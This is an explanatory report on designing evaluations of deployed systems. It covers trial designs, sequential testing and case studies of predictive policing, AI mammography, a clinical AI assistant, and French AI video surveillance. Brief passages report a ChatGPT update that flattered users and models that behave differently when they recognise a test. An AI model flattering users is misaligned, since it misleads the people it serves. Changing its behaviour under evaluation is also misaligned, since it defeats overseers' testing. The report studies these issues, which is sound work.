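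With 500 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The trial now needs about 40,000 patients per group, from 81 hospitals. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range of correlations for teaching programmes and clinical sites. At a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 26. According to *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, planners often don't know which value to use because reliable estimates are hard to get before the trial.

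Enrolling more patients at the same hospitals soon adds little information. At a within-hospital correlation of 0.01, 500 patients from one hospital provide as much information as 83 independent patients, 5,000 provide as much as 98, and no number provides more than 100. A comparison of two hospitals with two others therefore has at most 200 effective patients per group. That is enough to detect a fall in deaths from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and even this is optimistic because the formula works badly with so few hospitals. A city that tests software at two police stations has the same problem.

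### What the comparison can attribute to the system

A large sample can show that something changed without showing why. Before-and-after comparison is the weakest of the common designs, because anything else that changed over the same period can be mistaken for an effect of the system. These other changes can be large. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates changed more while a single OpenAI model was in use than from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during deployment.

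Using matched areas as a control group removes the trends that all the sites share, but the choice of sites can still bias the result. Police might put face matching at stations where crime has just peaked, and crime there would probably have fallen anyway.

Cluster randomisation deals with this by choosing the sites by lottery, so that differences between them, including unmeasured ones, balance out on average. With only four stations, though, the lottery can easily put the two busiest in the same group.

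In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system and sites join in random order until all have it, as Brown and Lilford (2006) describe in *The stepped wedge trial design*. At each step, researchers can compare the sites that have joined with those still waiting. Each site also serves as its own comparison, which makes the design more efficient than an ordinary cluster trial, according to the *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*. But more sites have the system late in the trial than early, so the estimate of the system's effect will include any trends over time unless the analysis adjusts for them.

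The stepped wedge design suits staged deployment because the sites have to join in some order, and randomising that order adds little work. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* recommends the design where a phased rollout is inevitable, and rates its evidence above that of most non-randomised evaluations. However, the trial ends with the system in use at every site. Brown and Lilford consider the design particularly suitable where people expect the intervention to do more good than harm, but that expectation is often disputed for a high-stakes system. A government that uses the design for such a system needs real power to stop the rollout between steps. Once the last site has joined, no comparison group remains for harms that emerge later.

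Software companies use canary releases, which send a small share of traffic to a new version. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a partial and time-limited deployment and its evaluation. If the new version fails on 20 per cent of requests and receives 5 per cent of the traffic, only 1 per cent of all requests fail. Companies can also assign individual users at random, which gives them large samples without the clustering problem.

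A canary release works best when the new version affects only the people who use it. Google warns that a bad version can also slow the old one if they share machines, which makes the new version look better than it is. A face-matching trial has a similar problem, since wanted people may avoid the trial stations and use the control stations instead, which would raise arrests at the control stations.

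| Design | What it compares | Main rival explanation for a difference | Who still lacks the system at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same sites, earlier and later | Anything else that changed | Nobody |
| Matched areas | Trial sites and similar sites | The reasons for choosing the trial sites | The matched areas |
| Cluster randomisation | Sites that a lottery put in different groups | Chance, if there are few sites | The control sites |
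| Stepped wedge | Sites that have joined and sites still waiting | Trends over time | Nobody |
| Canary release | Users of the new and old versions | Effects of one group on the other | Most users |

### Checking the results early

Evaluators have good reason to check results before a trial ends, since a harmful system should be stopped early. But the usual tests assume a single look, at a sample size fixed in advance. Under that condition, when a system has no effect, a test at the 5 per cent level will wrongly find one about one time in 20. Each further look adds another chance of a false finding. An evaluator who looks five times at regular intervals, and stops at the first significant result, will report a nonexistent effect about 14 per cent of the time. With unlimited looks, a false finding is eventually certain. A police force that reviews its figures every month and declares success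 in the first good month makes this mistake, even if it acts in good faith.

Sequential tests correct the error by setting a stricter threshold that covers all the looks together. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, case by case, that the system has an effect. If the system has no effect, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The evaluator can check the gambler's total after every case and declare an effect once it reaches £20, while keeping the risk of a false finding over the whole trial at or below 5 per cent.

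Letting engineers check the results at any time, instead of once, makes the estimate less precise. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the method that Netflix uses for canary releases. By its formulas, 10,000 observations would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points if the engineers looked once, and about 2.8 points if they could look at any time. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points while still letting them look at any time would take roughly four times as many observations.

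Sequential tests are well worth their drawbacks when faults are large. In one Netflix test, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect that videos were slower to start. The company's older tests would have needed 30 minutes or more, and its developers habitually ran them repeatedly. Lindon and colleagues also add a rule for stopping when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without such a rule, a sequential test of a harmless change could run forever.

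In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues apply the same idea to failures that nobody has thought of. Their method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind of failure, and a developer can check the bound after every test. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent. That is a modest assurance for a high-stakes system, and the bound does not measure how serious a new failure would be.

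### What a larger sample does not cure

Some harms appear only at a scale that no trial reaches. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of one million, but will occur about 100 times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to a much larger set of queries. The forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

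Extrapolation of this kind doesn't help when the harm comes from wide use itself. If the software at one trial station mistakes a traveller for a wanted person, the traveller can take another route. If every station in the country uses the same software and the same list, the police may stop that traveller everywhere. A trial at two stations can't show this, however many people pass through them.

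A short trial can also miss slow harms. Following 100,000 people for a month reveals nothing about an injury that takes a year to develop. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody was specifically measuring flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began a full rollback on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time. Running the same test on more users would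 only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update.

The rule of three treats harm as a random event with a constant rate, but people adapt to a system as they learn about it, and an attacker looks for one request that works and then repeats it. Kaur therefore argues that a clean set of fixed requests is weaker evidence than an expert's failed attack. Suppose an expert's attack would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed attack cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean requests if dangerous models caused harm on 1 in 1,000 requests and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. But the expert's whole campaign counts as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The campaign also can't cover methods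 that attackers invent after the release. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for this reason.

Early users are rarely typical of later ones. Suppose a system harms one in 1,000 elderly users and nobody else, and that elderly people make up 1 per cent of the volunteers in a trial but 30 per cent of later users. A trial of 10,000 people would include 100 elderly people, and there would be a 10 per cent chance that any of them was harmed. Among a million later users there would be about 300 cases. If no harm occurred in the trial, the rule of three applied to all 10,000 volunteers would give a reassuring upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the rate of harm, but the bound for elderly people would be 3 per cent. Li and colleagues show how to correct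 for such differences by giving more weight to people who are underrepresented in the trial. This requires knowing how later users will differ, and it can't work for a group that is missing from the trial.

Finally, the system may change during the trial. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of its programming tool Claude Code, each affecting different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which the company at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in complaints. The company's own tests did not initially reproduce the problems, and two unrelated experiments made one of the faults harder to detect. Another of the changes had passed several weeks of internal testing.

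Updates also reduce the number of uses that count towards a safety claim. If a company records three million uses without harm in a year but updates the system every month, only about 250,000 of those uses were of the current version. The upper bound on that version's rate of harm is then 12 in a million instead of one in a million. To count the other 2.75 million uses, the company has to assume that none of the eleven updates made the system more dangerous.

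## Randomised trials of algorithmic tools in policing and health

Police forces and health services have tested algorithmic tools in randomised trials, assigning them by lottery to people, places or days. In most of the trials described here, though, the result didn't determine what happened to the tool.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where new ones are likely, and police then patrol those places. The idea was once "all the rage" and drew crowds of police leaders to conference sessions, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief*. Three American trials tested predictive policing between 2011 and 2016.

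Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial. The police department grouped six of its 13 districts by crime level and drew lots within each group to assign three districts to the trial and three to a control group. For 29 weeks in 2012, officers in the trial districts used maps of the blocks where a statistical model, built by the department's own analysts, predicted property crime in the coming month. Officers in the control districts used ordinary maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups made extra patrols on overtime, so the trial compared two kinds of map.

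RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found that property crime fell by about 40 crimes per trial district and 24 per control district compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to about 90 more. Each trial district had started with about 360 crimes. RAND calculated that a trial of this size could detect a fall in crime only if it was about 30 per cent or more.

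The police only partly followed the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree what officers should do in the marked blocks, but the meetings never took place. One command stopped people for minor offences and asked them about burglaries, while the other concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime on the project fell from about 1,150 hours in June to 410 in September because of illness, leave and a shortage of willing officers.

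During the first four months, property crime in the more active command fell by 35 per cent relative to its control districts. RAND warned against reading much into this, because the evaluators had chosen the period after seeing how the hours fell, and equally large gaps between the two groups had opened several times before the trial. They also concluded that Shreveport couldn't have kept making the maps and acting on them for more than about six months. The programme was short of people well before the evaluation appeared in 2014.

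*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Los Angeles that randomised days instead of districts. An algorithm and a crime analyst each chose 20 squares, 150 metres wide, for the coming shift. A random number generator then decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen the squares. The trial covered 510 days in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

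The algorithm predicted crime more accurately than the analysts did. On days when officers used its maps, 4.2 per cent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles took place inside the squares it had marked, compared with 2.2 per cent for the analysts.

Whether the patrols reduced crime is less clear. Mohler and colleagues reported an average fall of 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps. The effect with the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. They estimated both effects from how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares, but the lottery decided only which map officers used, not how long they stayed. Officers may have had less time to patrol on busy days, which would make patrols look effective even if they did nothing, though this bias should affect days with either map.

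A direct comparison of the days shows hardly any difference. In the Foothill division, which had 62 days of each kind, 346 of these crimes occurred on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. Chance could produce or hide a difference of about 15 per cent in Foothill, so a real fall of 7 per cent remains possible.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of ways for police to use crime forecasts. Researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll-call which areas the HunchLab software had picked. The second group also had a marked car that patrolled only those areas, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The control districts had no access to the software. The trial covered property crime for three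 months in 2015. The researchers then reassigned the districts at random and spent three months on violent crime.

In Philadelphia's predictive policing experiment, marked cars reduced property crime in the predicted areas by an estimated 31 per cent. Neither of the other methods produced a meaningful fall. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a US Justice Department review, reports that violent crime rose significantly where officers were only told about the areas at roll-call, and concludes that the experiment as a whole did not have its intended effects.

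The 31 per cent is based on very few crimes. In the five control districts, only 68 property crimes took place in and around the predicted squares during the trial shifts, so a 31 per cent cut would mean about 21 fewer. The plausible range therefore runs from roughly a halving to no change, even before allowing for similarities within districts. The control districts also had no extra car, so the trial can't show how much of any fall was due to the software rather than the car.

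The patrol cars had no tracking equipment, so researchers rode along on about 100 shifts to see what officers did. They found that officers could not stay inside squares little bigger than a city block, so they added the surrounding squares to their analysis. This was sensible, but it changed the outcome measure after the trial had begun. Officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring, so the software also varied its choices slightly, which made it somewhat less accurate.

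HunchLab's developer sold it to ShotSpotter in 2018, two years before the results appeared. Because of the sale, Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote their paper without the log files that showed which variables the forecasts depended on.

The Los Angeles police used PredPol, a commercial version of the algorithm tested in the trial, for years afterwards. In 2019 the department's inspector general could not establish from its data whether PredPol reduced crime. The police chief ended the programme in April 2020, citing financial pressure from the pandemic. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business.

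### Evaluators with something to gain

George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who co-wrote the paper on the Los Angeles trial, also co-founded PredPol. Another co-author, Sean Malinowski, worked for the Los Angeles police. These interests matter more for some of the findings than for others, though they don't show that any finding is wrong.

In the forecasting comparison, the authors had little room to favour their product, because both maps were complete before the random draw and each burglary either fell inside a square or did not. The estimate of crime reduction depended much more on their choice of statistical model. One reasonable analysis gives a fall of 7.4 per cent, while a simple count of crimes on the two kinds of day shows almost none. When evaluators can profit from a favourable result, they should commit to the analysis before the trial, and someone without a stake should repeat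 it.

The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the Los Angeles study as "very rigorous" and the method as effective. The rigour rating does not show whether a different analysis would have given the same answer. In Shreveport, the police had built the model and had reasons to want it to succeed, but an outside institute with federal funding evaluated it and reported no detectable benefit.

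### AI-supported mammography

The largest of these trials, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place in the Swedish breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

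An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. In a later analysis, the detection rate was 29 per cent higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

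Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next appointment. The protocol defined success in advance as a rate with AI no more than 20 per cent higher than with standard reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met the criterion. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers present, compared with 73.8 per cent without it.

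ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12 per cent. The trial didn't establish this, since an increase of up to 18 per cent also fits the data. The benefit is uncertain in another way too. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, about six in seven of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Many may still have been worth finding early, but two years of follow-up can't show how many.

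In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the study's leader, Kristina Lång, says that many Swedish regions had already started to use AI in screening by the time the final results appeared in January 2026. The regions already had the earlier results, and the final ones supported their decision. Worse results would have been harder to act on. Lång describes adoption as little more than adding software to existing IT systems, but dropping the AI would mean finding a second reader for most mammograms again, and breast radiologists are in short supply.

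### Language models in primary care

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, introduced its language-model assistant in steps. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda began with a fixed-rule system, then added a language model that commented only when a clinician asked. After an audit of 100 randomly chosen cases, Penda developed a version that checks clinicians' notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In a study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with this version made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

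Fewer errors in the records don't necessarily mean healthier patients. The follow-up trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. A panel of doctors judged the cases without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI.

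Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit or rule out a worthwhile one.

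The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the panel rated 92 per cent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases and disregarded it in almost a quarter. As in Shreveport, the trial measured the combined effect of the tool and people's uneven use of it.

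Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice. The outside panel and the published protocol left them less room to influence the main result than the Los Angeles researchers had.

Before the trial, Bilal Mateen of PATH, the health organisation that sponsored it, said in GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* that the question was whether the tool reduced treatment failures. Afterwards, he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Some findings support wider use, though none came from the trial's main test. The panel gave better ratings to notes and treatment plans written with AI, and reviewers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. The model cost 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about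 15 cents, but the researchers added this cost analysis after the trial.

### Why health care has more trials

Health care has many more units to randomise than policing. MASAI assigned more than 100,000 women individually, whereas the Shreveport trial had six districts. Medical outcomes are also easier to count. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a doctor who doesn't know the patient's group can judge whether treatment failed. Police trials usually count reported crimes, although victims don't report every crime. None of the three trials used unjustified stops, the harm that people fear most from predictive policing, as its main outcome.

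Drug regulators have required trials for decades, so health care has the staff, registers and habits to run them even when no regulator demands one. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that Penda's tool was outside its remit, but the researchers still needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national science commission. A safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

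An American police department can usually buy and use forecasting software without comparable review. Residents can't opt out of a trial that covers their whole district, whereas 322 eligible patients declined to join Penda's trial. Mohler and colleagues point out that police can't ethically leave an area without patrols to provide a clean comparison. Police trials therefore compare one kind of policing with another, which makes any difference smaller and harder to detect.

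### Are trials too slow for AI?

Critics of randomised trials argue that an AI model will be out of date before a trial's results appear, and that findings from one place may not hold in another. The dates of these trials give the first objection some support.

| Trial | Last patrol or enrolment | Main results | The tool by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | December 2012 | 2014 | Staffing had already dwindled during the trial |
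| Los Angeles | January 2013 | 2015 | On sale as PredPol |
| Philadelphia | January 2016 | January 2020 | Sold and renamed |
| MASAI | December 2022 | January 2026 | In use in many Swedish regions |
| Penda | July 2025 | Summer 2026 | Newer models available |

Much of the delay comes from publication and follow-up rather than randomisation. Penda enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but the journal took from December 2025 to June 2026 to accept the paper. A health service that runs its own trial can see the results much sooner. MASAI's delay was unavoidable because researchers had to wait two years to learn which cancers the screening had missed.

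Faster trials often answer an easier question. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, now includes a randomised study in which 101 doctors worked through six cases each in April 2026, some of them with GPT-5.4, a much newer model than Penda's. An automatic grader scored their written plans, so no patient's health was at stake. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested assistants that help patients prepare for an appointment, over six months through Google's health app. It compared them with a plain chatbot, so it can show which kind of AI prepares patients better, but not whether either is better than no AI.

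A trial can remain useful after its software is updated. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms whose outcomes were already known. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. Both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Developers can check each update this way in much less time than a new trial takes.

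Stored cases are less useful for testing an assistant whose value depends on how people respond to it. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. But if clinicians keep disregarding much of the advice, a better model may help patients only a little.

The objection that trials are too slow is strong for tools with small benefits. Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At Penda's enrolment rate, that would take more than three years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that time. Researchers could instead test the policy of using whichever version is current. The result would apply to the tool as clinics use it, though it would average over good and bad updates.

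Platform trials, which share one control group and add or drop treatments as they go, are another way to keep up with new versions of a tool. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design during the Covid-19 pandemic and showed within about three months that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. A hospital network could similarly assign clinicians at random to no AI, the current version or a new one. Each version would still need enough patients of its own, and a control group becomes harder to justify once early results look good.

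The strength of the second objection, that results may not transfer, also depends on the tool. MASAI's saving of 44 per cent came from replacing a second reader, so a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram can't expect the same saving. The rise in detection has more support elsewhere. The European panel cites non-randomised studies that found increases of 17 and 18 per cent. In policing, the algorithm's advantage varied with the analyst it was compared with. In forecasting tests it predicted 2.2 times as many crimes as the analyst in one Los Angeles division, but only 1.4 times as many as the analyst in Maidstone, England. Penda's clinics were private, urban and already regularly audited, so its assistant might help more in clinics with lower standards, or fail there for lack of good records.

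A stepped-wedge trial, in which sites adopt a tool in random order, could test whether earlier results hold in new settings as the tool spreads. Swedish regions were adopting AI screening at different times anyway, so drawing lots for the order would have let researchers measure its effects across different populations and newer software versions.

Software that users can switch on and off also suits the Los Angeles design, in which a random draw each day decides which method to use. The design produces many comparisons quickly, although one day's patrols may still affect crime on the next. It also makes the software easier to withdraw. The Los Angeles analysts kept making their own maps throughout the trial, so the police could have stopped using the algorithm at the next shift.

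## Police trials in France and Britain

France and Britain have both tested AI surveillance on crowds, and neither chose the places or days at random. France ran its trials under an experimental law with an expiry date and an evaluation committee. British police relied on their existing powers, and no statute set an end date for their pilots. In both countries, some results were weak and others were hard to interpret, and use of the technology grew afterwards.

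### The French experiment

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, bought software that analyses footage from street cameras before anyone had settled whether it was legal. In 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, concluded that police could use such software in public places only if parliament passed a law allowing it. The same year, security problems at the Champions League final near Paris led official inquiries to call for such a law in time for the 2024 Olympics. Parliament passed one as Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023.

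Article 10 allowed police, fire services and the security staff of the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris metro operator (RATP) to run the software on live footage until 31 March 2025. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious danger to people. A decree listed eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The law banned facial recognition. The software could only raise an alert, and a person then had to look at the footage and decide what to do.

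A prefect, the central government's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. In its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, accepted Article 10 because of limits like these. The court added that a prefect must end an authorisation at once when the reasons for it no longer hold.

The law also required an evaluation before the permission ran out. According to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the committee had an independent chair and two groups of members. One group had 13 outsiders, including four members of parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The other had ten seats for the police, the transport operators and other services involved. These services supplied most of the figures,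 and each chose its own way of counting.

The evaluation began late. The committee started work in February 2024 but did not formally exist until June, after officials had chosen the suppliers and written the technical requirements. Operators first used the software in live operations on 19 April. The committee settled its evaluation protocol on 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. The protocol listed measures such as the number of false alerts and staff interventions, but no result would decide whether the software stayed in use.

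The government had hoped to compare several products, so it ruled that no company could be first choice in more than one of three regions. Almost all the testing then took place in the Paris region, where the first choice was Wintics, which had also won the public transport contract. Cannes was the only city to take part, and it used a product from Videtics. A third company won a region where nobody ran a trial. By the end of 2024 the experiment had covered 33 events, about 70 places and about 800 cameras, and payments to suppliers came to roughly €880,000.

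### Results by operator

| Operator and period | Kind of alert | Alerts | False | Useful, by the operator's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Entry to a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 41 | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 | 21 |
| SNCF, six events | Entry to a forbidden zone | 893 | 233 | No figure |
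| Paris police, Paralympics | All kinds | 431 | 45 | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | All kinds | 37,194 | No figure | None needed an officer on the spot |

The transport operators most wanted to detect abandoned objects. SNCF sets up a security cordon around about 14,000 of them a year. But in the metro during the Olympics, the software raised 42 correct alerts and 151 false ones, and only two alerts were useful. At SNCF's stations, it misidentified benches, signs, puddles and reflections as luggage. It could also fail to detect a bag's owner who was sitting down or wearing the same colour as the wall. Staff considered 21 of SNCF's 102 correct alerts worth checking, and the other 81 were for cleaning equipment.

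The software was much better at detecting people in forbidden zones, such as railway tracks. About four in five of these alerts were correct at RATP and about three in four at SNCF. But RATP passed on only 11 of its 1,222 correct alerts for possible action. One reason is that an alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks counts as correct, though nobody needs to respond. RATP also said that its stations were full of security teams during the Games.

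SNCF recorded seven interventions that followed from alerts, three of them before the Olympics. In one case, a video operator spotted someone on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord, and police later arrested the person. SNCF's share of the supplier payments was about €229,000, or about €33,000 per intervention, excluding staff costs. A longer trial would have spread the setup costs over more cases, and preventing one serious accident on the tracks could be worth far more than that.

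SNCF's figures are not entirely consistent. It reported that more than 80 per cent of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, so fewer than 198 were false. Of those, 168 were for abandoned objects, which leaves fewer than 30 that could have been for forbidden zones. But SNCF counted 233 false forbidden-zone alerts over all six events, and the other five events produced only 179 forbidden-zone alerts in total, true or false, so at least 54 of the false ones must have come from the Olympics. SNCF may have changed its definition of a false alert partway through.

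The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers weren't yet familiar enough with the software. During the Paralympics they counted 431 alerts, 55 of which led the control room to act. The Comité d'évaluation found only one police intervention in the whole trial that depended on the software. It happened at Vaires-sur-Marne, outside Paris, where cameras covered a large area with no permanent patrols. The software there also raised many false alerts for animals, insects and branches moving in the wind.

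At the Cannes film festival, up to 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer on the ground. The weapon detector gave false alarms for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and it missed some of the guns carried by police officers. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen better camera positions and raised the alert thresholds. The system now detected soldiers' rifles, and one alert sent officers to a funfair, where they found a blunt sword that someone had won as a prize.

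The police and Cannes also tested detectors for fires and fallen people, with very poor results. Car headlights and illuminated signs set off fire alerts, and in Cannes the software once flagged the pavement as a person lying on the ground.

### What nobody measured

None of these figures measures how often the software missed something. During the Olympics it correctly flagged 42 abandoned objects in the metro. If passengers left 50 objects in view of the cameras, it found 84 per cent of them, but if they left 500, it found only 8 per cent. To find out how many it missed, staff would have had to watch a sample of the footage or stage incidents, such as leaving a suitcase on a platform. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for such sample checks, but only some operators made any, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage incidents.

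The committee got one easy check done, on whether the software had missed any police patrols in the forbidden zone at Vaires-sur-Marne. The software had detected two, and nobody had asked whether there had been others. The police looked into it and found that there had been no others. SNCF staff did a similar check on crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but it was less informative because none of the cameras set to detect overcrowding could have seen the crowding.

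Missed events matter because operators could reduce false alerts simply by making the software less sensitive. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software raised no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. SNCF and Cannes had so few of these alerts that the committee couldn't tell whether the detector worked. Cannes also cut its false alerts partly by raising thresholds, which may have made the software miss more events.

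The trial had no comparable stations or venues without the software, so it can't show whether the software made anyone safer. RATP said it had halved its response time after an alert, but faster responses matter only if the alerts are worth responding to. The committee judged the software's practical value "limited but real". A Paris police officer told the committee that the software was perhaps the future, but not the present. Most of the staff the committee interviewed liked the system, and five of the six SNCF video operators in an internal survey wanted the trials to continue.

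### Three expiry dates

The committee reported in January 2025. It declined to say whether the trial should be ended, extended or made permanent, calling that a political choice. It also said the trial couldn't support a general judgement on AI in video surveillance, because it had covered only a few special events and very few products. Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, had already told a parliamentary committee in September 2024 that he was personally very much in favour of an extension and that the police would push for one.

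Early in 2025, parliament added an extension to a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council removed it on 24 April, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, noted in a later submission to the court. Under the French constitution, an amendment must have at least an indirect connection with the bill it amends, and the Council found none. The Council did not rule on whether the extension itself was acceptable. The bill became law without the extension on 28 April (Journal officiel, *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025*, 2025).

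By then the original permission had expired, on 31 March. The sunset clause had worked, though only because people who wanted an extension made a procedural mistake. For at least ten months, police and transport operators had no legal basis for using the software on live footage. This gap could have provided a useful comparison of the same stations with and without the software. But with so few interventions, the comparison would have needed much better records than most operators had kept.

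The government tried again with a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Article 35 extended the experiment to the end of 2027. Parliament adopted the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), on 5 February 2026. The new expiry date was more than two years before the Games, so a further extension was already likely if the police were to use the software there.

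The next extension came within months. Nuñez had become interior minister, and his bill on public order, known as Ripost, contained an article to prolong the experiment and widen its scope. The Sénat debated that article in May 2026. Parliament passed the bill in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The article on the software remained in the law as Article 50 and extended the experiment to 2030.

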